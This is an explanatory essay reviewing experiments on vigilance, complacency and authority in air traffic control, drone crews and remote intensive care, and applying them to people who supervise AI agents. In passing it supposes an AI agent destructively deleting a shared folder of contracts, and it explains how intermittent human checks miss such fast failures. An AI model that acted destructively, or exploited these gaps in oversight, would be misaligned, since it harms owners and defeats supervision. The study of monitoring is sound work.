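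An earlier experiment found little harm from handing over part of the search. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students with no air traffic control experience watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Software alerted half of them to potential conflicts, but the researchers made it miss two conflicts per person. They expected the alerts to cause complacency, but the students with alerts found 35 of the 40 conflicts that the software missed, and the students without alerts found 36 of the same 40. Those with alerts took longer to find the first missed conflict (28 seconds against 14), but about as long as the others to find the second, near the end of the session.

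Controllers can also remain responsible for traffic after losing much of their control over it. Endsley and colleagues tested ten controllers under ordinary rules and under three versions of free flight that gave pilots increasing freedom. In the freest version, pilots changed course without telling anyone, but the controllers still had to keep the aircraft apart. Controllers kept track of fewer aircraft under the freer versions, and knew less about where those aircraft were going and whether they were following instructions.

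The controllers' workload rose on two of the three measures, whereas it fell for the monitors in the experiment by Willems and Truitt. This may be because the monitors watched a recording they could not affect, while the controllers were responsible for keeping unpredictable aircraft apart. The controllers made seven separation errors in the freest condition and six in the other three combined, which is too few to support a conclusion. Observers rated the controllers' performance lower in the two freest conditions than under ordinary rules, but the controllers reported no difference.

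The experiments suggest that experienced people who stop controlling busy traffic tend to understand it less well and react to it later. Doing less of the work probably accounts for some of this, but how much the loss of authority adds is unknown. The monitoring role was new to the controllers, so practice might reduce the effect. A full shift of monitoring could make it worse, because the sessions lasted only 30 minutes and the vigilance decrement often takes longer to appear. Controllers are also unusually good at tracking many moving objects, so other monitors may cope less well.

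The results also may not apply to people who monitor machines. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) argues that losing authority to pilots may affect a controller much as losing it to automation would. That is reasonable, but none of these experiments compared the two.

### Management by exception

Free flight would have left controllers the power to step in when something went wrong. This arrangement is called management by exception. In 1911 the engineer Frederick Taylor recommended a version of it in which managers received only short summaries, with an assistant marking anything unusually good or bad. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied whether controllers could step in effectively under this arrangement.

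In one experiment, four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher worked from a static picture of a future radar screen and mock pages from a future rulebook. In the scenario, two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft reported that it was starting to climb, then lost its radio and its altitude signal. Nobody could tell how high it was or where it would land. The group had to handle the problem under free-flight rules, with no time limit.

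The controllers discussed several ways to intervene but never agreed on one. One controller proposed taking charge of all the incoming aircraft and spacing them five miles apart. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might use twice the space needed. They also considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, but that would flood the controller with messages when she was busiest. Taking charge of only the leading aircraft seemed risky because nobody knew what those behind would do. A general warning would give pilots little information, since the silent aircraft's intentions were unknown. One controller eventually asked, "do we have to do anything?", and another pointed out that the incoming pilots could see the aircraft better on their own displays.

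Dekker and Woods explain the difficulty by distinguishing an anomaly from an exception. An anomaly is a departure from what people expect of the process itself, such as an aircraft that stops reporting its altitude. An exception is a judgement that whoever is in charge is not handling the situation well, or will not be able to. The lost radio was an anomaly, but it was an exception only if the surrounding pilots would fail to keep clear, which the controllers could not tell from the radar.

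Controllers deciding when to intervene face what Dekker and Woods call a double bind. Waiting shows them whether the pilots are coping, but it also uses up the time they need to act. An early intervention has to be broad, because nobody knows yet which aircraft the problem will affect. It slows traffic, may overload the controller and is hard to justify to pilots who see nothing wrong. A late intervention is easier to justify but harder to carry out, because the controller takes over a situation that is already getting worse, must give detailed instructions, and has time to direct only a few aircraft.

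Supervisors in newly automated steel plants faced the same problem in the 1970s. They often could not tell whether the control system was already correcting a fault or whether stepping in would disrupt the correction, and they frequently let faults escalate.

The study shows in detail how a group of experts reasoned, but it can't show how often controllers would fail in practice. The participants were new to the rules and were discussing a still picture. Even without the time pressure a working controller would face, though, they could not agree on a solution. Dekker and Woods report that the same trade-offs appeared in other simulated incidents, including thunderstorms and losses of cabin pressure. They argue that training cannot remove the dilemma. That seems right about the basic trade-off, but practice could still help controllers judge more quickly whether pilots are coping.

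An alarm can alert the controller when some measured quantity, such as the predicted distance between two aircraft, crosses a threshold, but she still has to judge whether to step in. If the threshold is low, the alarm goes off for many conflicts that the pilots would have resolved themselves, and she has to pick out the rest. If it is high, most alarms are real, but each one leaves her little time to act in a situation she may not have been following. Using a threshold moves the choice between acting early and acting late from the controller, who can see the particular case, to a designer, who has to make it in advance for every case.

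An alert on the shared folder in the earlier example would have the same weakness. It would interrupt many ordinary clean-ups if it went off after ten deletions, but the contracts might already be gone if it waited for five hundred. A more accurate alarm could give the owner the same confidence earlier, but the owner would still have to decide whether the agent was making a mistake or doing its job.

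Controllers may not learn from experience when they should intervene. When a controller intervenes early and nothing happens, she can't tell whether she prevented an accident or interrupted pilots who were about to turn away. Dekker and Woods suggest that controllers may therefore gradually start intervening later, until a close call frightens them into acting early again.

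## Experiments on vigilance and complacency

Air traffic controllers who lost their authority over busy traffic noticed conflicts later, but they had also lost most of their usual work. Research on complacency, which grew out of a wartime problem with radar crews, has found that people who keep full power to correct a fault often miss it too.

### The clock test

During the Second World War, Allied aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. *Workload Transition* recounts that these trained and motivated observers missed more and more of the blips the longer they kept watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he built a laboratory version of the task.

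*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a pointer like a clock hand moved in regular steps against a plain white background, and the observer had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Detection fell steeply during the first half-hour of the two-hour session and more slowly after that. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. Later experiments replaced the pointer with letters, lines or tones but kept the same structure. The observer sees or hears a long series of events that need no response, with an occasional one that does, and the researchers compare hits, false alarms and reaction times early and late in the session. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* reports that the decline can begin within five minutes in demanding tasks.

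An observer's hits can fall for several reasons. She may have lost sensitivity, meaning that she is worse at telling a double jump from a single one. She may see as well as before but want more evidence before she reports anything, in which case her false alarms fall too. Or she may have lapses, when she isn't attending at all. Hemmerich and colleagues report that one study linked the decrement to all three, while later studies using the same method found consistent evidence only for caution and lapses. The cause matters to anyone who depends on a monitor. A rest might reduce her lapses, but it won't help much if she sees a fault and keeps quiet because her last three warnings were wrong.

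### Depleted resources, boredom and loss of agency

One explanation of the decrement is that continuous watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than that supply recovers. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which performance declined more when the task also required people to hold locations in memory. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early theories that blamed monotony for lowering the brain's arousal could not explain why people find these tasks tiring and stressful.

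Boredom theories hold that the mind wanders because the task demands too little. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes two sets of experiments in which greater motivation and interest slowed both the growth of mind wandering and the decline in performance. These results are hard to explain if the decline comes from a depleted supply, since interest in a task shouldn't refill it. A defender of that idea could reply that motivated people use more of the supply they have. Other theories treat the decline as a choice, in which people keep comparing the task with other things they could be thinking about.

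People may also stop attending because nothing they do affects what happens. Mackworth's pointer moved the same way whether or not the observer reported a double jump. If this loss of agency contributes to the decrement, monitors without authority should show the largest decrement. The idea fits theories based on motivation and choice, because a report that changes nothing is worth little effort. But Lupiáñez and colleagues, who conclude that no single theory explains the decrement, do not list it among the main competing accounts, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. A direct test would give two groups the same display and button but connect the button for only one group.

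### Watching automation while doing something else

Unlike the observer in the clock test, who looks for a signal, someone who supervises automation looks for signals that the automation fails to handle. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this with 40 people, who worked on a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions.

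*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the main experiment, with 24 of these participants. Each person used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, while software monitored four gauges showing temperature and pressure. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of the gauges drifted from its normal position. Usually the software turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the gauge and press a key, which corrected it immediately. If the participant didn't respond, the fault cleared by itself after ten seconds.

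The participants therefore had effective authority over every fault the software missed. For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 or 9 of every 16 faults caught. For the other group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected constant reliability to make people complacent, because they would form an early opinion of the software and stop questioning it.

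The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the group with variable reliability did better in every later period. After 40 minutes it was catching more than 80 percent of the faults the automation missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. A later paper from the same laboratory, in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, edited by Morrison (1993), reports that people under unchanging automation detected about 32 percent of faults on average, with poor detection apparent after about 20 minutes. The same people had found more than 75 percent of faults when they watched the gauges without the software.

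In the final 20 minutes, the software caught no faults. The constant group improved but did worse than the variable group. Both groups did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the variable group had not neglected its other work to monitor better.

When the researchers removed the joystick and fuel tasks, leaving participants only the gauges to watch, they detected the software's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable. This result matters as much as the poor detection in the main experiment, because it shows that reliable software made people stop looking only when they also had something else to do. The students in Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment, who also had no other task, found nearly all the conflicts that their software missed.

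This gives an organisation some reason to assign its monitors no other duties, but it is weak evidence of how well they would do if faults were a month apart. Even the more reliable software missed two faults every ten minutes, which gave the people monitoring it good reason to keep looking.

In another experiment in Morrison's collection, eight pilots did better overall than non-pilots, but automation made them worse at finding faults too. They found about 70 percent of faults without the software, and about 55 percent of the faults it missed when they were using it.

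### Waiting for a single failure

To get closer to real systems, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had the software fail only once. One group did all three flight tasks, another watched only the gauges, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. In the first and third groups, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. People who watched only the gauges did equally well early and late, which again suggests that competing work caused much of the poor monitoring. But performance also declined in the simple task, so removing other work does not always keep a monitor attentive. The display may also have to be interesting enough to hold her attention.

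Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested whether people get better at monitoring a system as they gain experience with it. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Monitoring also got worse with experience, although an employer would normally expect practice to make a monitor safer. It was also worse when the displays took more thought to interpret.

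As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Bailey's dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), appears to report the same studies and adds that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation were poorer monitors overall. These results don't establish that trust caused the misses. Reliability could raise trust and separately give people less reason to look, so teaching staff to distrust the system might not improve their monitoring.

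### When looking away is reasonable

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explains complacency by where people direct their attention. As Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) summarise the argument in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a person with both manual and automated tasks shifts attention towards the manual ones, then notices failures in the automated ones late or not at all. Eye-tracking studies support this, because people who missed automation failures had looked at the relevant part of the screen less often. Two attempts to fix the problem by moving the automated display to the centre of the screen failed, so attention involves more than where people look.

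But shifting attention away from a reliable system may be the right decision. Critics of the early experiments, including the engineering psychologist Neville Moray, objected that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone who divides her time perfectly between several tasks will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one of them fails. On this view, researchers should first work out how often a person ought to check, and call her complacent only if she checks less often than that.

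A small calculation shows how the right amount of checking depends on how often a system fails. Suppose each check takes time that is worth 1 unit in other work. A failure costs 200 units, and a check catches 90 percent of the failures that are present. The average gain from a check is then

gain = chance of a failure × 0.9 × share of the loss she can prevent × 200 − 1

| Chance that a check coincides with a failure | Gain if she can prevent the whole loss | Gain if she can prevent a tenth of it |
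|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 17 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.8 | −0.82 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −0.82 | −0.98 |

If she can prevent the whole loss, she should stop checking once failures are rarer than 1 in 180, but if she can prevent only a tenth of it, the threshold rises to 1 in 18. Weak authority, or none, could therefore reduce vigilance by making each check less worthwhile, even without fatigue or boredom.

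The calculation doesn't justify leaving every system unchecked. If a failure would cause a loss of 200,000 units, checking is worthwhile even when the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000. The person who checks may also bear little of that loss while doing all the work of checking, so skipping the check may be sensible for her but reckless for her employer.

She also has to know the failure rate, and a clean record is weaker evidence of a low rate than it looks. If *n* independent checks find no failures, a common statistical rule is that the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/*n*. To be confident that failures are rarer than 1 in 180, she would need about 540 clean checks, and more if her checks sometimes miss a failure. If someone changes the system, she has to start the count again.

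People in these experiments did not follow the calculation closely. In the 1992 report, some participants used software that missed seven faults every ten minutes, and others used software that missed two. The first group had far more to gain from each look but did not detect a larger share of the missed faults. Each group had only about six people, however, and Merritt and colleagues cite another study in which people did detect more failures when reliability was lower. Even in that study, they did worse than people working without automation.

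Some of what looked like complacency may also have been obedience to the instructions. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated, but also to catch whatever the software missed. Many workplaces give the same mixed message when they automate a job and assign its supervisor new duties.

### Returning the task for ten minutes

If people lose touch with a task because software does it, doing the task themselves for a while may help. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this with the same flight simulation. After 40 minutes with the software, some participants took over the gauges completely for ten minutes and then handed them back. In a second version, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. Control groups kept the software throughout.

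An early account in Morrison's collection gives figures for 18 people without flying experience. Before the change, all groups caught about 35 percent of the missed faults. Afterwards, those who had taken over caught about 62 percent on average, while the control group caught only about 30 percent in the first ten minutes. Both versions of the remedy worked about equally well, and experienced pilots benefited too. The improvement faded over the remaining time, but in a further experiment, a second ten-minute turn half an hour after the first kept performance above its original level.

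This is good evidence that inactivity harms monitoring, because ten minutes of work improved later performance on an unchanged task. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of authority. Participants could press the key to correct a missed fault before, during and after their turn, so the turn gave them more work but no new authority. It also gave them practice and frequent feedback, because they had to find all sixteen faults in those ten minutes themselves. The work, the practice or the feedback could explain the benefit. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) reports that regular feedback alone can help, to a degree that depends on the person's cognitive ability.

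Switching too often may hurt performance. In a preliminary analysis of another of the Navy-funded experiments that Morrison collected, participants who more often switched the joystick task between themselves and the software tended to perform worse.

### Noticing that a system has become worse

The flight experiments tested whether people notice a particular fault. A monitor may also need to notice, without an alarm, that a system has started to make more mistakes. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, with 60 people who checked software that inspected smartphone screens for scratches.

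Participants first worked through at least 60 items to learn the software's reliability, which was either 75 or 90 percent. Over the next 100 items, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each result and pressed a "Failure" button when they thought the software had become less reliable. Each person did this in 12 scenarios.

Tan and colleagues estimated how large a drop it took for half of the participants to press the button. After 40 items, the drop had to be about 10 points, whichever level the software had started from. After 100 items, a drop of 2.5 points was enough if the software had started at 75 percent, and 4.6 points if it had started at 90 percent. People who had begun with the better software seemed slower to accept that it had changed.

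Their fitted model suggests that this was mostly caution about reporting a failure. When the software did not change, a typical participant had about a 31 percent chance of reporting a failure by the end if it started at 75 percent, and about a 9 percent chance if it started at 90 percent. A real drop of 5 points raised these chances to about 68 and 55 percent. People with the better software reported fewer real declines but also raised far fewer false alarms, and they distinguished a real decline from no change at least as well.

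Detecting a small drop in reliability is hard for anyone. Software that is 90 percent reliable makes about ten errors in 100 items, and chance commonly moves that number up or down by three. A drop of 5 points adds only five errors, so even a person who counts every mistake needs a long series to be confident. Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise a system's performance over time, so that the monitor doesn't have to keep count in her head. A summary would help only if the errors were counted correctly, which was possible in this experiment because participants could see whether each screen was scratched.

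### From gauges to AI agents

A person who supervises an AI agent often works under the conditions that produced poor monitoring in the flight simulator. The agent usually succeeds, its failures come at unpredictable times, and the person has other work to do, which is often why she uses an agent. The reasoning about the value of a check applies to her whether she is watching a live feed or deciding how carefully to read a permission prompt. An update can also change an agent's reliability without any visible sign, so a long record without failures may come from a version she is no longer using.

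These experiments don't imply that a person reading an agent's output becomes unreliable after 20 minutes, or that she will catch a third of its errors. A participant in the simulator knew exactly what a fault looked like, and could spot it at a glance and correct it with one key. Someone who reads thousands of lines of an agent's reasoning and code has to work out what the agent was trying to do, whether the method is sound and whether the text matches what actually happened. She can read a mistake and take it for good work, and if she doesn't understand the code, checking more often won't help her the way it would have helped the participants in the simulator.

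Reading a long record of an agent's work also differs from vigilance in the strict sense. Hemmerich and colleagues use "vigilance" for watching in which little happens, and "sustained attention" for more intense and continuous processing, such as driving in city traffic. Reading the record is closer to sustained attention. It may hold a reader's interest better than watching a clock hand, and she can slow down, search or reread, whereas a fault on a gauge disappeared after ten seconds. But she also has to keep a lot in memory, and Bailey and Scerbo's results and the research on depleted resources suggest that this makes monitoring worse.

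A programmer who supervises a coding agent could likewise take back some of the work, writing part of the code herself each week to stay familiar with it. The simulator experiments make this worth trying, but they measured benefits over less than two hours on a task that people learned in minutes. A programmer who has lost track of a large body of code may need much longer than ten minutes to understand it again.

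## Studies of drone crews

Most of the experiments on vigilance and complacency lasted two hours or less. Military drone crews do similar work for a whole shift. Nothing may happen for hours, and then a mistake can kill someone. Some researchers have given volunteers long simulated missions, and others have tested serving crews at work.

### Who flies, who watches and who decides

Much of this research concerns the MQ-1 Predator, an armed drone that the US Air Force flew over Iraq and Afghanistan. A crew near the runway launched the aircraft and handed it over to a crew in Nevada, who controlled it by satellite. The satellite link delayed both the video and the crew's commands, so their responses to events took effect slightly later. The delay mattered less in routine surveillance, because automation did most of the flying.

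MIT News describes shifts of up to 12 hours in which the operator mostly watches and waits for events such as someone entering or leaving a house. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) quotes a Predator pilot who said action made up 10 percent of the job and called the rest "sheer boredom".

In drone operations, a pilot flies the aircraft, a sensor operator points the camera, intelligence staff study the video, and a commander elsewhere often decides whether to strike. The sensor operator therefore controls what the camera sees but may only be able to monitor and advise on the strike. In the US strikes that killed civilians in Uruzgan in 2010 and in Kabul in 2021, the people watching the video were not the ones who decided to strike.

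### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Hart studied boredom with a simulation in which each participant supervised three aircraft and a boat for four hours. Software planned the routes and tracked any targets the vehicles found. Participants chose areas to search, identified targets, answered messages and approved weapon launches. They also had to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. One hidden target became available each hour, so nobody could finish early.

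Participants sat in groups of three in a mock control room, each running a separate mission. They had a spare screen with internet access, and could use their phones, read, eat and talk. Each received $125, and the best performer won a $250 gift card. The software crashed for nine of the 39 participants, leaving usable data from 30.

Hart coded video recordings of the participants to see what they were paying attention to. On average, they gave the mission their full attention 34 percent of the time and watched it while doing something else 22 percent of the time. For the remaining 44 percent they weren't watching at all, mostly because they were reading, doing homework or using their phones. One participant slept for nearly half an hour. The share of time they spent fully attentive fell by 13 percentage points from the first hour to the second and by about 7 more by the third, then levelled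 off.

The required tasks took up less than 2 percent of the four hours, but participants spent about 11 percent of the time working the controls. Those who had to review a plan every 10 minutes were no busier overall than those who had to review one every 30 minutes, because everyone gave themselves extra work, such as ordering more searches. Participants who used the controls more were faster at finding and destroying targets, but their vehicles tracked known targets less well, because the software tracked best without intervention. A bored supervisor with full authority may therefore disrupt automation that is working properly.

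*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) appears to report the same experiment. It emphasises that distraction did not always ruin performance. The second-best participant scored only 1 percent below the best, although he was distracted for almost a third of the session (Hart puts it at 37 percent). Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

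Hart describes how the runner-up managed this. He argued about politics with another participant for about two hours, with his back to the screen, but turned round to check his mission about 42 times an hour. Whenever he did, the woman he was arguing with also looked away, but usually at a project on her own laptop instead of at her mission, and she was not among the top performers. The winner hardly spoke and gave the mission her full attention 75 percent of the time.

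These cases show that someone can do well by switching attention, but not how often it works. Hart looked closely at people who had already done well, and others may have switched just as often and done badly. Across all participants, full attention correlated modestly with better performance (0.37), but the result was just short of statistical significance.

Distraction also did less harm in the simulation than it might elsewhere, because the software alerted the operator to events. A window opened when a vehicle found a target, a tone sounded when a message arrived, and a button blinked when a new plan was ready. The runner-up therefore needed to respond to these alerts, and seldom had to notice a fault without one. The owner of the contracts folder would have had no such help unless the agent or its harness detected the mistake.

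Even a person who checks often can miss a fast failure. If 42 brief checks are spaced evenly over an hour, one comes every 86 seconds, and a failure that starts at a random moment goes unseen for 43 seconds on average. An agent that emptied a folder in 40 seconds would finish before the next check slightly more than half the time, and the person would still need time to decide and act. Frequent checks are enough for slow failures, such as a vehicle gradually losing a moving target.

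The experiment is good evidence that participants' attention declined, but it is unclear whether they also reacted more slowly as the hours passed. Mastracchio and colleagues report that reaction times "generally decreased", which literally means that people responded faster, perhaps because they were getting used to the controls. But the same sentence describes a decline in attention, so they may have meant that reactions got worse. Hart gives only averages for the whole session, which don't settle the question.

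Hart also compared the results with those of an earlier, much busier version that lasted ten minutes. The quiet version produced both the best and the worst scores. More than a third of its participants destroyed both hostile targets, but five participants destroyed none. In the busy version, nobody destroyed all five targets, and everyone destroyed at least one. The two versions differed in too many ways to show that boredom caused the wider spread. But an organisation that looked only at its crews' average performance could overlook a few people who were achieving almost nothing.

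Operators who watch the screen can still judge badly. In a two-hour simulation, 131 students supervised four drones and checked software's answers on two image tasks, counting shapes and telling enemy tanks from friendly ones that looked almost the same. Accuracy on the tank task declined over the session, especially when the software was less reliable. The students also agreed with the software less often on that task as time went on, so increasing reliance on it does not alone explain their growing errors. They had to confirm or change each answer, which shows that requiring a person's approval does not protect against a decline in that person's judgement.

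### Reminders to pay attention

If switching attention at the right moments works for some people, a well-timed reminder might help others do it. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested this with nine students in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Each student completed two four-hour missions on different days, one with alerts and one without, in varying order. Each alert was four doorbell-like chimes played through wireless headphones. The alerts became more and less frequent in waves, in a pattern based on the runner-up in Hart's experiment and unrelated to events in the mission.

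The alerts did not significantly change how well the students performed or how they divided their attention. Scores were slightly lower with the alerts, and some students found it confusing to be reminded to pay attention when they already were. The students had little need for reminders, since on average they gave the mission their full attention 64 percent of the time and were distracted only 12 percent of the time. They were also less prone to boredom than most people, according to a questionnaire.

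Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest that alerts may still help people who are easily distracted. Their evidence comes from one participant, the least attentive of the nine, who was distracted for 31 percent of his session with alerts. He was the only one whose attention rose and fell with the number of chimes. He scored above the group's average with alerts and below it without them.

This is weak support. His own score was lower with alerts than without them, although that was his first session, so inexperience could explain the difference. A chance result is also plausible, because if the researchers tested nine unrelated correlations at the usual 5 percent level, at least one would appear significant by luck about 37 percent of the time.

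Reminder chimes are still worth testing on people who struggle to stay attentive. The students paid less attention in the second session, when they felt they could meet their goals with less watching, so more people might need reminders in a trial that lasted weeks. Over that time, people might also learn to ignore chimes that carry no information.

### Crews at the end of a shift

Thompson, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, tested 12 pilots, 13 sensor operators and 3 intelligence staff who were flying real Predator missions over Iraq and Afghanistan from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Unlike volunteers in a simulation, they knew that people could die if they got distracted. The unit ran three shifts of eight and a half hours, day and night.

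Before and after a shift, each person spent ten minutes pressing a button as soon as a number appeared on a small screen. Reactions were 10.9 percent slower after the shift, and the slowest tenth of reactions were 17.8 percent slower. Night shifts had the largest effect. The number of responses that took over half a second did not rise significantly.

The slowing was only a few hundredths of a second, which would make no practical difference to someone who has minutes to decide what to do. It matters as a sign of lower alertness, which might also make a person more likely to overlook something on the video. But the researchers did not measure what crews overlooked during their missions.

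Pilots also flew a short manoeuvre in a simulator before and after a shift. After the shift, their airspeed errors nearly tripled, while their control of altitude improved slightly and that of heading hardly changed. Thompson and colleagues suggest that this was because the display showed how quickly altitude and heading were changing, but pilots had to work out the change in airspeed themselves. If so, a display that calculates more for them could help tired monitors.

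Two-thirds of the participants rated their work as at least moderately boring, including 92 percent of pilots and 62 percent of sensor operators. Those who found it more boring tended to react more slowly, but they were already slower before the shift and did not slow down more than the others during it. Boredom may have harmed their alertness over a longer period, or tired people may find their work more boring. A general tendency to become bored did not predict slower reactions.

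About 54 percent of the participants met the survey's criteria for a sleep disorder caused by shift work, compared with 7 percent of crews on the E-3B Sentry, a radar aircraft with its crew on board. All the Predator pilots and sensor operators were within the Air Force's limits on flying hours, so those limits may do little to protect people who work rotating shifts from fatigue.

### Fatigue without the video

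Hours of watching video may not fully explain this fatigue, because mechanics were tired too. *A Survey of Fatigue* (Thompson and Tvaryanas, 2006) covered 172 crew members and mechanics from a Predator squadron and a Sentry squadron. The Predator squadron was more tired on four of the five questionnaires, and its mechanics were about as tired as its crews. Mechanics don't spend their shifts watching surveillance video, so workload or a shortage of staff may explain much of the difference between the squadrons. The comparison is imperfect because all the Predator mechanics were deployed in Iraq, while the Sentry mechanics were at home.

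The exception was the questionnaire about difficulty concentrating, on which the two squadrons did not differ significantly. This was the measure closest to vigilance, so the survey offers little evidence that watching from a distance caused a particular problem with attention. It doesn't rule one out, because people can misjudge how well they are keeping track, as Willems and Truitt's air traffic controllers did.

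### Changing the shifts

After the first results, the Predator squadron changed its schedule. Pilots had been changing shifts every week and sensor operators every three months. Under the new schedule, everyone worked six days, took three off, and changed shifts once a month. *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue* (Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 66 of the squadron's pilots and sensor operators in December 2006 and found no significant reduction in fatigue. Nearly half reported enough daytime sleepiness to affect their work and safety.

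Schedules may still matter despite this result. The squadron had too few people to adopt all the recommended practices, and some crew members preferred other arrangements. The new schedule also slowed the rotation for pilots but sped it up for sensor operators. Earlier tests had suggested that fast rotation was more tiring, so a benefit to pilots could have hidden harm to sensor operators. Tvaryanas and colleagues used a computer model to compare alternative schedules, and none improved on the existing one. They concluded that the main problem was a staff shortage, which left people too little time to recover.

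Shorter turns at the controls might help more than a different rotation. Thompson and colleagues cite Army tests in which crews on flights of eight to ten hours became worse at finding targets at night and reacted more slowly, while crews on three-hour flights did not. But shorter turns mean more handovers, and several military drone accidents happened during a handover or because of one. Air traffic controllers also make errors most often in the first 15 minutes after taking over. The Army crews preferred longer turns because they felt these helped them keep track of the situation.

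An organisation that rotates its monitors has to weigh the benefit of a rested person against the loss of one who knows what is going on. Overlapping shifts could reduce the problem but would need more staff, which the Predator squadron did not have.

### Attention when people can act

In a simulation, researchers know when each target appears, so they can measure how long participants take to find it and how often they miss it. But the participants are mostly students, and the most they can lose is a gift card. Serving crews have training, real responsibility and months of fatigue, but nobody has a complete list of what appeared on their video and what they missed. Researchers could measure detection under real working conditions by adding harmless test events to serving crews' video and counting how many the crews report.

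Most of these people could also act on what they saw. The volunteers could order a search or refuse a weapon launch, and the Predator pilots could steer the aircraft. Their attention declined anyway, as in the experiments on complacency. The studies can't show whether it would have declined more without that authority, because none compared people who had authority with similar people who did not.

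Two other drone simulations come a little closer to that comparison. In one, participants' detection of threat warnings declined over about half an hour. In a follow-up, participants who detected a threat could destroy it with the computer mouse, and the decline disappeared. This result fits the loss-of-agency explanation of the vigilance decrement, but using the mouse also gave participants more to do, the same complication as in the air traffic control experiments.

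## Remote intensive care with and without authority to treat

Remote intensive care comes closer than the drone studies to comparing similar people with and without authority. Intensive care specialists, called intensivists, and nurses watch patients in several hospitals at once from a central office. They see test results, software alerts and live readings from the bedside monitors, and they can often talk to staff through a camera and speaker in the patient's room. The bedside doctors decide how much the remote team may do, so, unlike in the air traffic experiments, teams doing much the same monitoring have different amounts of authority.

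Authority to treat can save time. Suppose a remote intensivist notices at three in the morning that a patient's blood pressure is falling. If she may treat the patient, she orders a drug and the bedside nurse gives it. If she may only advise, she first has to reach the patient's own doctor, who may be asleep or busy with someone else, and persuade him. She sees the problem at the same moment in both cases, but treatment starts later in the second.

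UMass Medical School's *Remote electronic monitoring helps critically ill patients* describes a team with the authority to order tests, treatments and changes to life support. The team checked how bedside staff responded to alarms and stepped in when the response was slow and the patient was unstable. Among 6,290 adults in seven units, hospital mortality was 13.6 percent before the programme began and 11.8 percent afterwards. The team also audited whether patients were getting the recommended routine care, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to its authority to treat.

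Even a remote doctor without authority to treat can always call the team at the bedside. These studies can therefore compare treating with advising, but they don't test a monitor who has nobody to tell.

### Doctors who chose how much to delegate

*Association of telemedicine for remote monitoring of intensive care patients with mortality* (Thomas, Lucke and colleagues, 2009) covers six intensive care units in five US hospitals, with 2,034 patients before remote monitoring began and 2,108 after. Local doctors gave the remote team full authority to treat 655 of the later patients, or 31.1 percent. For the rest, the team could intervene only in life-threatening events.

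The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 12.0 to 9.9 percent. After Thomas and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, the risk of death was 0.85 times what it was before. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 0.71 to 1.03, so the difference was not statistically significant. Sicker patients survived more often under remote monitoring, while less sick patients did no better or did worse.

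This is weak evidence for or against the value of authority, because the later group in the main comparison includes patients under both levels of authority. If only the patients under full authority had benefited, the average would have shown about a third of their benefit. The remote team could also treat the other patients in the most time-sensitive emergencies, so even they weren't monitored entirely without authority to treat.

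*Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes* (Sadaka, Palagiri and colleagues, 2013) separately examined two levels of remote authority in a 17-bed community hospital unit, which a team in another state watched around the clock. When the service began, each hospital doctor chose a level. Under the limited level, which covered slightly more than half, the remote doctor could treat urgent problems and start standard treatments that the hospital had approved. Under the higher level, the remote doctor managed the patient fully. The unit's death rate fell from 7.9 to 3.8 percent, and the paper reports similar findings at both levels but doesn't give the figures.

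This counts against a simple rule that more authority saves more lives. The doctors chose the level of authority in advance, so they were less likely to hand over only their sickest patients. But 84 patients died in the unit after the service began, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference between the levels. The limited level also let remote doctors treat emergencies and start standard treatments, which may be most of the authority that matters.

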